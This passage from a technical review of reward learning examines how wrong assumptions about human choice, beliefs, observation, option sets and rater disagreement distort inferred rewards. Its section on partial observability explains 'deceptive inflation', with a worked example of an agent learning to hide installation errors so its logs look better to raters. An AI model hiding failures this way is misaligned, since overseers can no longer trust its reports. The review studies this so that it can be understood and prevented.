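Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous rule is safe, even if real behaviour is always close to its predictions. This result covers the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy rules. However small the permitted difference in behaviour, two reward functions that rank policies in opposite orders can produce policies that differ by less.

The simplest example is a person who is nearly indifferent. With β = 1, someone who prefers A to B by 0.02 chooses A 50.5% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.5% of the time, so a shift of one percentage point reverses the preference. If the learner then chooses wrongly, the person loses only 0.02, but the distance measure counts this as a complete reversal because it ignores the size of the loss.

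Skalse and Abate foresee this objection and show that the theorem still holds if all reward functions must have the same overall size. Their proof meets this condition by adding a lot of potential shaping, which doesn't affect choices, so the person can still be nearly indifferent between A and B. If the difference between A and B had to be 1 in either direction, the person would choose A either 73% or 27% of the time, and any shift of less than 23 percentage points would leave the ranking correct. The theorem therefore gives less reason to worry about high-stakes choices than its wording suggests.

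### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan reach a more hopeful conclusion, but they first prove that a tiny difference between real and assumed behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred reward if the possible actions are continuous. Suppose a person can set a dial anywhere from 0 to 1 and wants a low setting. Their choices follow the Boltzmann rule, except that each setting in an interval one trillionth wide around 0.999 is a billion times likelier than the rule predicts. This interval accounts for only about six choices in 10,000, and the KL divergence from the Boltzmann rule is about 0.01. But if a learner that assumes the Boltzmann rule observes only a setting of 0.999, it will conclude that the person wants high settings.

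In the theorem, an adversary chooses the person's quirk after seeing the data. Each recorded action must also be the single most likely one. The setting in the example meets this condition, but a random sample of actions almost never would, so Hong and colleagues consider this failure unlikely in practice.

Their second theorem gives a bound. Let *D* be the KL divergence between real behaviour and the learner's prediction at the true reward, averaged over the states the person visits. Under a condition on curvature, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most 2*D*/*c*, where *c* measures the curvature. With unlimited data, the argument takes three steps:

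1. At the true reward, the learner's model predicts the data worse than a perfect model by exactly *D*, measured in average log-probability.
2. The best-fitting reward can't do better than a perfect model, so its advantage over the true reward is at most *D*.
3. If the average log-probability curves downwards at a rate of at least *c*, a reward at distance *x* from the best fit does worse by at least *cx*²/2. The true reward is therefore at a distance where *cx*²/2 is at most *D*.

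Hong and colleagues require the curvature condition for real behaviour as well as for the learner's model. One step of their proof treats an average over the real data as a KL divergence at a different reward, but the two aren't equal in general. The argument above avoids this step and needs the condition only for the learner's model. The argument also explains why the dial example doesn't contradict the bound. The failure there came from an unrepresentative sample, and with enough random data the learner would see that the person nearly always chooses like someone who wants low settings.

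A bounded error can still be harmful. In the comparison of C with B, the divergence is only 0.028. If the difference is known to lie between −2 and 2, *c* is about 0.105, so the error can be at most 0.73, and it is actually 0.5. The comparison of A with B has an equal error in the opposite direction, and together the two errors reverse the ranking of A and C.

The curvature condition can also fail in ordinary problems. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which moving up is the best choice if the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. Seeing someone move up is then evidence for both ranges, and a slightly wrong model can lead the learner to infer the wrong one.

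Hong and colleagues also derive limits on *D* for errors in the discount factor or the dynamics, but the limits are very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the limit is 500. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether such errors do much harm in practice.

#### Simulated and human demonstrators

The first experiments used three grids of 8 by 4 squares. The agent earned 3 for reaching a goal, 1 for stopping at a nearer waypoint and 0 for falling into lava, and 30% of its moves went in an unintended direction. The learner was given everything except the reward for the goal. In Hong and colleagues' simulations, people who underestimated how often moves go wrong took the dangerous route to the goal too often, and people who discounted the future too heavily settled for the waypoint. The divergence and the error in the inferred reward both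 grew with the bias, and small divergences always went with small errors.

The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward parameter was the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines would push the spacecraft sideways.

Hong and colleagues studied real mistakes by recording ten people playing a version with simpler controls. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the pooled recordings and used it as the true human policy. They then gave the learner a series of models that mixed near-perfect play with this human policy in different proportions. The error in the inferred position of the pad shrank as the human share grew.

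This evidence is encouraging but limited. Each model in the series was a direct step towards the right answer, whereas a researcher who improves a model of human behaviour may correct one mistake and introduce another. The program also combined ten people into one average player, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when different players make different mistakes.

#### Why the two sets of results agree

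Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the distance between parameters, because doubling every reward produces a large distance without changing any decision. They also object to the assumption that only one reward function fits the data best, which is usually false, and to the lack of evidence that the curvature condition normally holds.

These criticisms are fair, but the conclusions differ mainly because the studies leave different amounts of the reward unknown. Suppose a person can have 1 now or θ ten steps later. The true θ is 3, and the person discounts at 0.97 while the learner assumes 0.98. The later reward is worth 3 × 0.97¹⁰ = 2.21 to the person, so the learner infers that θ is 2.21/0.98¹⁰ = 2.71. This error is modest, and it shrinks as the discount factors get closer. The learner can't attribute the person's behaviour to an enormous gain followed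 by an enormous loss, because it can change only θ. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible reward functions could remove the counterexamples behind their negative results. In the experiments on grids and Lunar Lander, the learner had to find only one number. A neural network that scores every state can represent far more reward functions, so the experiments are weak evidence of how it would respond to the same mistakes.

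### People who are teaching or still learning

A person who knows that a learner is watching may choose an action because it is informative. Suppose a household robot needs to know whether someone likes only apples or likes apples and pears equally, and it starts with a 75% probability that they like both. A person who simply takes what they like will choose an apple if they like only apples, and either fruit with equal probability if they like both. A person who is teaching will choose a pear if they like both, because an apple would be ambiguous. The table shows how often the robot guesses correctly after one choice.

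| Person | Robot assumes the person is just choosing | Robot assumes the person is teaching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Just choosing | 75% | 62.5% |
| Teaching | 75% | 100% |

If the robot assumes the person is teaching and sees them take an apple, it becomes certain that they like only apples. But someone who likes both fruits and is just choosing will take an apple half the time. Assuming that the person is just choosing loses some of the information a teacher provides, but never does worse than 75% here. This asymmetry is fairly general. A robot with the right model of a person does at least as well on average as a robot with any other model, so treating ordinary choices as lessons can't help. With a literal-minded robot, a teacher who chooses examples it will understand does at least as well as someone who isn't teaching. That isn't guaranteed for a teacher who chooses examples for a more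 sophisticated student than the robot.

A second choice would often reveal the robot's mistake. A person who is teaching would never pick an apple and then a pear, because a teacher who likes only apples would never take the pear, and one who likes both would never take the apple.

People who are still learning a task cause a different problem, because their early choices partly reflect inexperience. Suppose a beginner tries two tools equally often for 50 attempts, then chooses the better one in 90% of the next 50. The better tool accounts for 70% of all 100 choices. With β = 1, the learner infers a reward difference of 0.85 from the full record, whereas the later choices alone would give 2.2. It ranks the two tools correctly but underestimates the difference, and it could misrank the better tool against others the person already knew how to use.

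Hong and colleagues simulated beginners in Lunar Lander by stopping the demonstrator's training early. The error in the inferred position of the landing pad was again proportional to the divergence between the beginner and an expert. Their learner treated the beginner's skill as fixed, so the experiment didn't test whether a record of the beginner's improvement could help the learner.

### Whether behaviour can reveal the choice rule

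Since every choice rule is only approximately right, a designer might let the learner infer the rule and the reward together. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that behaviour alone can't determine both, even for a learner that knows what the person would do in every situation and prefers simple explanations.

They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is any function that turns a reward into a policy. Suppose someone eats cake every evening and says that they want to lose weight. At least four combinations fit:

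| Planner | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Always does what is best | Cake matters more than weight |
| Does what is best but gives in to temptation | Weight matters more than cake |
| Always does what is worst | The negative of the first reward |
| Ignores the reward and follows a list of habits | Nothing matters |

With suitable details, all four predict the same behaviour in every situation, so further observation can't separate them. The person's statement doesn't show which is right either, because talking is also behaviour. It counts as evidence only if people usually mean what they say, which is an assumption about the planner. Any reward function fits the behaviour if the planner can be anything. By the "no free lunch" theorem in the last section, a learner with no other information can't rule out regret of at least half the maximum possible.

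#### The argument about simplicity

The usual way out of such a problem is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the object. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Applying a planner to its reward gives the person's policy. A program that describes both therefore needs only a few more lines to produce the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself.
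2. A few extra lines also turn the policy into an absurd explanation. One such explanation consists of a planner that ignores its reward and follows the policy. Another combines a perfectly rational planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.
3. These absurd explanations are therefore among the simplest available.
4. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward leaves behaviour unchanged and takes only a few lines. Any sensible explanation therefore has an opposite of about the same complexity.

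The steps hold in any programming language that can express these operations briefly. Measuring running time as well as length doesn't help, because the planner that ignores its reward runs as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the absurd explanations above, but an explanation that uses one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest could still meet the requirement.

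Explanations of "about the same complexity" can still have very different probabilities. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit, so a difference of only 20 bits means odds of about a million to one. A learner with this prior might therefore strongly favour a reward over its negative, or the reverse. But which one it favours could depend on the programming language used to measure complexity, so there is no reason to trust that preference.

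Armstrong and Mindermann need a further claim to show that the absurd explanations are simpler than the sensible one, and they state it as a conjecture. They argue that a sensible explanation must include a great deal of detail about human error. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree, between and within cultures, about which behaviour is rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to work out what people want from their behaviour.

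#### Replies to the argument

The conjecture is the weakest part. If people do pursue something like a reward, with particular flaws, the shortest program for their behaviour may contain the reward and the flaws as separate parts. The sensible explanation would then be about as short as the policy, and the absurd ones would need extra code. The details about chocolate and wine don't count against this, because they affect behaviour and so belong in any program for the policy. Disagreement between observers is also weak evidence against it, since some of them may be wrong. But nobody has shown that the brain contains a separate reward. If it doesn't, the shortest program may have no part that corresponds to what the person wants.

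Another reply is that the same argument would cast doubt on physics. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and they don't doubt the laws just because someone could build an equally absurd explanation by leaving them out and listing every event. But a physicist can usually test a prediction without deciding which part of the explanation is law and which is initial conditions, whereas a learner that acts for a person has to separate what the person wants from how they choose. The four explanations of the cake predict the same behavior each evening, yet they lead to opposite conclusions about whether to buy more.

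A learner might also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, with a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat. Bob is playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and trust his confidence. If she calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above 50%, she wants to win. If she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below 50%, she wants to lose. The method works only if the learner knows which part of her reasoning represents the chance of winning, which is hard to establish in a human brain.

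Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. People must already share some of these, since they often agree about what others want. The conclusion holds even if the conjecture is false, because simplicity is still not a reliable way to tell a reward from its negative. The assumptions can be modest. When Hong and colleagues treated the crashes in Lunar Lander as mistakes, they assumed only that the ten players were trying to land.

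## Wrong assumptions about what people knew, saw and compared

A learner with the right choice rule can still misread people like the Lunar Lander players if it assumes that their understanding of the game matched its own model. It can also be wrong about how much of the result people saw or which alternatives they rejected, and it can treat feedback from people with different tastes as if it came from one person.

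### False beliefs about the world

Suppose a person can walk home over a footbridge in one minute or by road in three, and each minute of walking has a reward of −1. The bridge is safe, but the person believes it carries a 3% risk of a fall, which would have a reward of −100. They therefore expect a total reward of −1 − 3 = −4 from the bridge and −3 from the road, so with β = 1 they take the road 73% of the time. A learner that assumes the person knows the bridge is safe can explain this preference only by the walking time. Because the road takes two minutes longer and its reward appears to be higher by 1, the learner infers that each minute of walking has a reward of +0.5, and a robot that planned errands with this reward would choose the longest route available.

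Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested whether beliefs of this kind change the feedback people give. Their randomised trial had 211 participants, nearly all from Arizona State University and aged 20 on average. Participants helped plan routes for Elfie the Elf, who had to cross a grid with many holes to reach a cookie. For each of 20 maps, the experimenters calculated the best route on stable ground and the best route on slippery ground, where Elfie has a one-in-three chance of slipping towards a hole from any tile next to it. Each step lost 1 point, reaching the cookie gained 10 and falling lost 100. Avoiding one risky tile therefore prevents an expected loss of about 33 points on slippery ground, which justifies a long detour, but has no benefit on stable ground.

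The trial had four steps:

1. Every participant saw pictures of two kinds of ground, dry grass and ice. The experimenters then assigned each participant at random to one of them.
2. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely Elfie was to slip on a route beside the holes and on a route away from them. They also drew some routes themselves. These answers served as a baseline.
3. Each participant received one of two messages at random. One described the ground as stable and the edges as completely safe, and the other described the ground as extremely slippery.
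4. Participants rated the risk again and then gave three kinds of feedback in random order, on five maps each. They chose between two routes, corrected a planned route by dragging points on it, and placed up to five obstacles that forced Elfie to stop and replan.

The goal stayed the same throughout. Participants never saw Elfie walk a planned route, so they could not learn from the results. The messages described the ground without recommending a route, so that participants would be less likely to simply obey.

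The experimenters scored feedback by how much closer it came to the best routes for slippery ground than to those for stable ground. They then used a mediation analysis to divide the message's effect on feedback into a part that passes through the rated risk and a remainder. The first part is the message's effect on the rating multiplied by the rating's effect on feedback. The table gives the results in standard deviations, with 95% intervals for the first part.

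| Effect of the danger message, compared with the safe one | Grass | Ice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Increase in rated risk | 1.33 | 0.92 |
| Shift in feedback for each unit of rated risk | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Shift in feedback through rated risk | 0.59 (0.29 to 0.92) | 0.33 (0.15 to 0.55) |
| Remaining shift in feedback | 0.48 | 0.66 |

In total, the message shifted feedback by about one standard deviation on both grass and ice. Rated risk accounted for a little over half of this shift on grass and a third on ice, a difference that could be due to chance. The shift through rated risk averaged 0.46 across the two. The three kinds of feedback did not differ significantly, so these results don't suggest that replacing comparisons with corrections would avoid the problem.

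The total effect is the most certain result because the messages were assigned at random. Its division into two parts is less certain. Cautious people may both rate the risk higher and prefer wide detours, and the baseline measures only partly correct for this. On the other hand, a single rating on a five-point scale measures belief imperfectly, so some of the remainder may also come from beliefs, and some from obedience.

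Shaheen and colleagues did not train a learner on this feedback, so their trial shows that people's beliefs affect their feedback, but not how wrong the inferred reward would be. The messages were also blunter than most real misconceptions. Watching Elfie walk might have corrected some false beliefs, but Shaheen and colleagues point out that a user who wrongly fears a route may stop the agent before it tries it, which would leave the fear uncorrected.

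In grid simulations by Hong and colleagues, when simulated people held a false belief about how often moves go wrong, the error in the inferred reward grew fastest where that belief changed their behaviour the most.

#### Inferring beliefs and reward together

A learner can treat a person's beliefs as a second unknown and apply Bayes' rule to both:

P(reward, beliefs | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | reward, beliefs) · P(reward, beliefs).

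Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, do this with people's ratings of a robot's behaviour. The exact posterior is too complicated to calculate, so they approximate it with simpler distributions, a technique called variational inference. They tested the method in a simulation and with users whose beliefs about the robot were biased by its appearance. They report that it recovered the users' true preferences, which earlier methods could have misinterpreted completely.

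In the walker example, such a method would need to observe a second choice. Taking the road 73% of the time is equally consistent with a person who dislikes walking and fears the bridge and with one who enjoys walking and has no fear. A choice between two ordinary roads of one and three minutes would distinguish them, because the first person would take the shorter road 88% of the time and the second only 27%. The learner must still assume that the person feels the same about walking in both places. As the last section explained, behaviour cannot separate wants from errors without some assumption of this kind.

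*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) describes a method that first estimates how users believe their actions affect the world, then uses this estimate in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. In simulations, this produced accurate rewards from misguided demonstrations, while the standard method, which assumed that users knew the real dynamics, did not.

### Seeing only part of what happened

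People may understand the world perfectly and still not see everything an agent does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies a rater who sees only a log of the agent's work. The rater forms a belief about what probably happened and compares logs by the total reward they expect given that belief. The learner assumes that the rater saw everything. If what happened fully determines the log, the learner ends up maximising how good its work looks to the rater. DPO has the same problem, because it fits the same comparisons.

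A policy's overestimation error is the average amount by which the rater overrates its results, counting zero whenever the rater does not overrate them. Its underestimation error is the same for results that the rater underrates. Lang and colleagues use these to define two failures:

- **Deceptive inflation** occurs when a policy looks better than the truly best policy and has a larger overestimation error. The definition does not require any intent to deceive.
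- **Overjustification** occurs when a policy is worse than the truly best policy but has a smaller underestimation error. Their comparison is a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

They prove that if training selects a policy that looks better than the best one but is worse, at least one of these failures must occur. A policy's apparent value equals its true value plus the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. If the selected policy has a higher apparent value than the best policy but a lower true value, it must have a larger overestimation error, a smaller underestimation error, or both.

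#### Hiding an error message

In their simplest example, an agent has installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1, and can go on to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages during the installation, in which case a failure is hidden and subtracts an extra amount, set to 1 here. If the log mentions only the driver, the agent either stopped there or hid a failure. The rater's suspicion is the probability they assign to a hidden failure when they see this log.

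| Action after installing the driver | True value / apparent value: 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion | True value / apparent value: 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | 1 / −2 | 1 / −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, errors visible | 3.5 / 3.5 | −2.5 / −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, errors hidden | 3 / 4.5 | −3.4 / −2.9 |

In the middle column, the rater values the log that mentions only the driver at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. This is better than the −4 of a visible failure, so the agent learns to hide its errors. The rater overestimates the result by 1.5 on average, which is deceptive inflation. Hiding errors is worthwhile unless the rater's suspicion exceeds 83%.

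In the right-hand column, the rater is suspicious enough to prevent this, but stopping now looks like a cover-up. The agent attempts an installation that will probably fail, to show that it is hiding nothing, and loses 3.5 compared with stopping. This is overjustification. When the chance of success is above zero but below one third, stopping is best, yet no level of suspicion makes the agent stop. A hidden attempt produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success, so it always looks better than stopping.

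The rater's suspicion may have been accurate until training changed the agent's behaviour, as with the audit of elaborate answers in an earlier section. Once the agent has learned to hide every failure, a log that mentions only the driver always means that a failure was hidden. Lang and colleagues show that the apparent and true values would agree if the rater knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, but a rater who knew that much could give correct feedback without looking at the log.

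#### When the reward is recoverable

A learner that knows how raters interpret each log can sometimes infer the true reward. From their feedback, it can learn the average value of each log under the rater's belief, up to a constant. It can then recover the total reward of every course of events, again up to a constant, unless some other change to the reward function would leave all these averages the same.

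In Lang and colleagues' second example, the true rewards are recoverable. An agent installs Python, worth 1, and can then try to install NumPy, a package for calculations. Success adds 5 and leaves no message in the log, while failure subtracts 1 and leaves a message. A rater who sees only the message about Python is 90% sure that the agent also installed NumPy, so the rater values this log at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.5. A learner that treats 5.5 as the true value stops after Python, because it gets credit for NumPy without risking a visible failure.

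A learner that knows about the 90% can work out the correct value of a quiet success. A failed attempt at NumPy is worth −1 without Python and 0 with Python, so Python alone is worth 1. A quiet success must then be worth (5.5 − 0.1 × 1)/0.9 = 6.

In the CUDA example, the true reward cannot be recovered from the feedback, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the rater considers the two cases equally likely, adding 100 to the value of a success with suppressed errors and subtracting 100 from the value of a success without them does not change any of the feedback. A learner that settled on this altered reward would suppress errors.

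Lang and colleagues compared the two kinds of learner in four versions of these examples, using the exact choice probabilities of a simulated rater. The standard learner chose the wrong action in all four. The learner that knew the rater's beliefs chose the best action in three. In one of those three, the feedback did not determine the reward, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success to luck. They also prove that if the reward can be recovered, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward. In practice, beliefs differ between raters, and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complex system. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what raters expect about the features that matter for the reward.

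### The wrong set of options

A choice is informative only in comparison with what the person could have chosen instead. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye. The shopper never noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two packets will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

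Suppose the robot initially thinks the shopper is equally likely to prefer either packet, in each case by 2. With β = 1, someone who compared the packets would choose the preferred one 88% of the time, so after the shopper buys the expensive packet, the robot is 88% sure that they prefer it. The robot should still be at 50%, because a person who sees only one packet will buy it whatever they prefer. A rater who gives up on a long answer and picks the short one causes the same error, because the training data then show the long answer as rejected when nobody judged it.

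Freedman and colleagues sort such errors by whether the robot's assumed set of options leaves out options the person had, includes options the person did not have, or both. They also sort them by whether the person could have chosen the best option in the real and assumed sets combined. They exclude cases in which the person chooses something outside the assumed set, because the robot would detect an apparently impossible choice and could switch to a safe policy.

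The experimenters tested five classes of error in simulated grids where the robot had to infer how a person felt about lava and long routes. The simulated person always demonstrated the best route in their own set of routes. For each class, the experimenters drew six random pairs of sets in each of four grids. They measured regret against what the robot would have done with the correct set, so regret can be negative when an error happens to improve the robot's behavior.

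| Class | Error in the assumed set | Could the person choose the best option? | Robot's confidence | Average regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Leaves out real options | Yes | Usually too high | 0.04 |
| A2 | Includes unavailable options | Yes | Usually too low | −0.04 |
| A3 | Both | Yes | Usually too high | −0.001 |
| B2 | Includes unavailable options | No | Usually too low | 0.23 |
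| B3 | Both | No | Varies | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors did not change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. B3 had by far the highest average regret, but a single case with a regret of 24.7 accounts for about half of it.

The severe cases occur because in B3 the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set. Suppose a person can take only two bad routes, worth −10 and −9, and takes the second. If the robot's set contains that route and others worth −3 and −1, the person appears to have chosen the worst route on purpose. In one of Freedman and colleagues' grids, the robot concluded from such a choice that the person liked lava and long routes, when they disliked both. This cannot happen in the other classes if the person had at least two options of different value. In B2 the robot's set also contains the worse route the person rejected,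 and in the A classes the person chooses the best option of all.

Swapping the robot's set with the person's set turns an A1 error into an A2 error with the opposite regret, because the person still makes the same choice and only the correct interpretation changes. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is exactly zero if every pair of sets is as likely as its reverse. This result does not apply to a designer who always errs in the same direction.

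Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. The difference between A1 and A2 is weak support for this, since an average of 0.04 from 24 cases has a standard error of about 0.1. A better reason is that B3 cannot occur when the assumed set includes every real option. Extra options can still do harm. In another experiment, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and so overlooked a route that avoided the lava entirely. The robot assumed that the person had rejected this route, and the robot's regret was 0.67.

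### Raters who differ

Even if raters know the facts, see everything and choose between two stated options, they may want different things. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A by 0.1 and 40% prefer answer B by 1, and everyone always picks the answer they prefer. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry fit scores it log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher. But the average difference in reward is

0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.34,

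which favours B. As with the raters who favoured agreement, the fit gives no sign of the error.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects feedback but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is and which standard they apply. In their example, a chatbot gives advice on college admissions, and most of its users are well off. These users would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This benefits the majority slightly and greatly harms the students who need the grant.

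They prove that a reward model trained on such data ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average probability of beating the other answers. The theorem assumes unlimited data, the same number of comparisons for every pair, and a model that can give each answer any score. At the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its real number. The model predicts more wins for answers with higher scores, so those answers must also have more real wins.

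#### Compromise and majority

Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each of the others 55% of the time. Answer B beats A only 45% of the time but beats C every time, for an average of 72.5%. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although a majority prefers A. If raters had compared only A and B, the model would have ranked A first, so the ranking depends on which other answers are in the data.

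*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) links this tendency to the bland "safe average" style of some chatbots, which may come partly from the loss function and not only from deliberate safety training. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), Borda count selects the answer to which no group of raters strongly objects. This is true only if the strength of an objection is measured by how low a group ranks the answer. In the 60/40 example, Borda count selects A even though the minority loses ten times as much from it as the majority gains.

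*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) shows that if all raters prefer one course of action to another, the preferred one also has the higher Borda count, however much the raters disagree about everything else.

Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 55% who like A best pretend to prefer C to B, then B beats C only 45% of the time and its average win rate falls to 45%. C's average is 50% and A's is still 55%, so A now comes first.

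#### When comparisons reveal average welfare

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the ranking matches average welfare if each rater's departures from the average opinion are independent and have the same distribution for every answer, apart from some unusual distributions. This condition may roughly hold for random mistakes, but it does not hold when a grant matters a great deal to one group. They also prove that no method can always recover the right ranking from comparisons alone. In the example with 60% and 40%, the minority would make the same choices if it preferred B by only 0.1, but A would then be better on average by 0.02.

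This impossibility result assumes that raters never make mistakes. If each rater follows a Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, those who slightly prefer A choose it only 52% of the time, while those who strongly prefer B choose B 73% of the time. A wins 42% of comparisons overall and scores 0.31 lower than B, close to the true difference of 0.34. As in the last section, people's mistakes help show how much they care. With β = 20, however, raters make fewer mistakes, and A comes first again with 53% of comparisons.

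*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) studies raters who each follow their own Bradley–Terry model. It evaluates a training method by its distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best possible average utility and the average utility the method achieves. Its upper bounds on distortion rely on bounding the choice probabilities with linear functions of utility, which means the comparisons keep some information about average utility.

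The time raters take to choose can provide more information. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option by a set amount. People with stronger preferences tend to reach this point sooner. At β = 20 in the example above, the model predicts that raters who slightly prefer A take about 7.6 times as long on average as those who strongly prefer B, so response times would reveal a difference in preference strength that the votes hide. In practice, response times also depend on answer length and reading speed, and a learner would have to separate these effects from the strength of the preference.

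#### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a remedy called distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. One version estimates a mean and a variance, and another estimates the probability of each of several score levels. Both train on ordinary comparisons. A wide range suggests that raters disagree about an answer because of something missing from the model's input.

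They tested the method on HH-RLHF, in which half of the comparisons show which answer is more helpful and half show which is less harmful. The reward model is not told which standard applied. In the mean-and-variance version, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on the helpfulness data, 77% when it was trained only on the harmlessness data, and 53% when it was trained on both. The method therefore detected the mix of standards without labels showing which one applied.

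They also gave the models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The table shows how often each model scored the harmful answer above the safe one, and how often it agreed with raters about which of two answers to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

| Model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees about helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
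| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Score levels, both, judged by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Score levels, both, judged by a very low score in the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each answer by a score near the bottom of its estimated range; estimating the range did not help by itself. Using the low score penalizes answers that please some raters and alarm others, which is a sensible precaution when disagreement is a sign of danger. But it can also penalize an answer that is very valuable to a minority and slightly annoying to everyone else, such as the advice about the grant. The experiment tested only how the reward models scored answers, and did not train a chatbot on the scores.

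#### Rankings, ties and identities

Comparisons of two answers at a time may not reveal which groups of raters exist. Suppose half of all raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50 to 50, as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. Yet no rater in the first population ranks B first, while a third of raters in the second do. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that telling such populations apart requires rankings of three or more answers.

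Raters may also split evenly because they have no preference but must choose anyway. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when data can distinguish such forced choices from lasting differences between people. The distinction matters because either option disappoints half of the raters if they have opposite tastes, but nobody if they are indifferent.

If the data include each rater's identity, a learner can estimate a separate reward for each person. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds on LoRe (2025), which learns a small set of basic reward functions and describes each rater by how much weight they give to each one. The learner then needs only a few comparisons from a new rater, because it only has to estimate these weights. Giving each rater their own β is simpler, but it only lets people differ in how consistently they choose, not in what they want.

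The designer must still decide what to do with the separate rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists average utility, the utility of a particular group, personal utility and a robust combination as possible aims, and treats the choice between them as an open question. In the example with 60% and 40%, a personalised chatbot would give each user their favourite answer. Average utility would be 0.06 lower if everyone got B instead, and 0.4 lower if everyone got A.

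## Praise, approval and comparisons treated as reward

A learner can also be wrong about what the feedback measures. Rewards are meant to be added up, so two rewards of 1 are worth more than one. Praise often means only that an action was better than the alternatives, or better than the trainer expected. A learner that tries to maximize total praise may therefore never finish the task.

### Return and advantage

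The return is the total discounted reward from some point onwards. Let V(s) be the expected return from state *s* if the agent follows its policy, and Q(s, a) the expected return if it first takes action *a* and then follows the policy. The advantage of the action is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

An action has a positive advantage if it is better than what the agent usually does in that state. If the agent already follows the best policy, no action can be better, so the best action has an advantage of 0 and all worse actions have negative advantages.

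Suppose a trainer teaches a robot to walk to a goal three steps away, giving +1 for a step towards the goal and −0.5 for a step away. The discount factor is 0.9, and the feedback stops when the robot arrives. Going straight there earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Stepping forward and back for ever earns

(1 − 0.5 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.81) = 2.89,

so a robot that accumulates praise never arrives. Its best plan is to walk to the last square before the goal and pace back and forth there. A robot that takes the most praised action at each step reaches the goal in three steps.

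The trainer could prevent the pacing by taking off more than 0.71 for each step away, or by giving more than 2.11 for the last step. Subtracting 1 from every mark would also work, although it leaves the difference between a good step and a bad one unchanged.

| Behaviour | Total with marks of +1 and −0.5 | Total with marks of 0 and −1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walk straight to the goal | 2.71 | 0 |
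| Step forward and back for ever | 2.89 | −7.11 |
| Walk to the last square, then pace | 3.61 | −6.39 |

The pacing yields a net reward because the penalty for a step back is smaller than the reward for a step forward. Exact advantages would not have this flaw. Without discounting, and when actions have deterministic results, an action's advantage is its true reward plus the change in V. The changes in V cancel around any loop, as in potential-based shaping, leaving only the loop's true reward.

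### Trainers who praise too much

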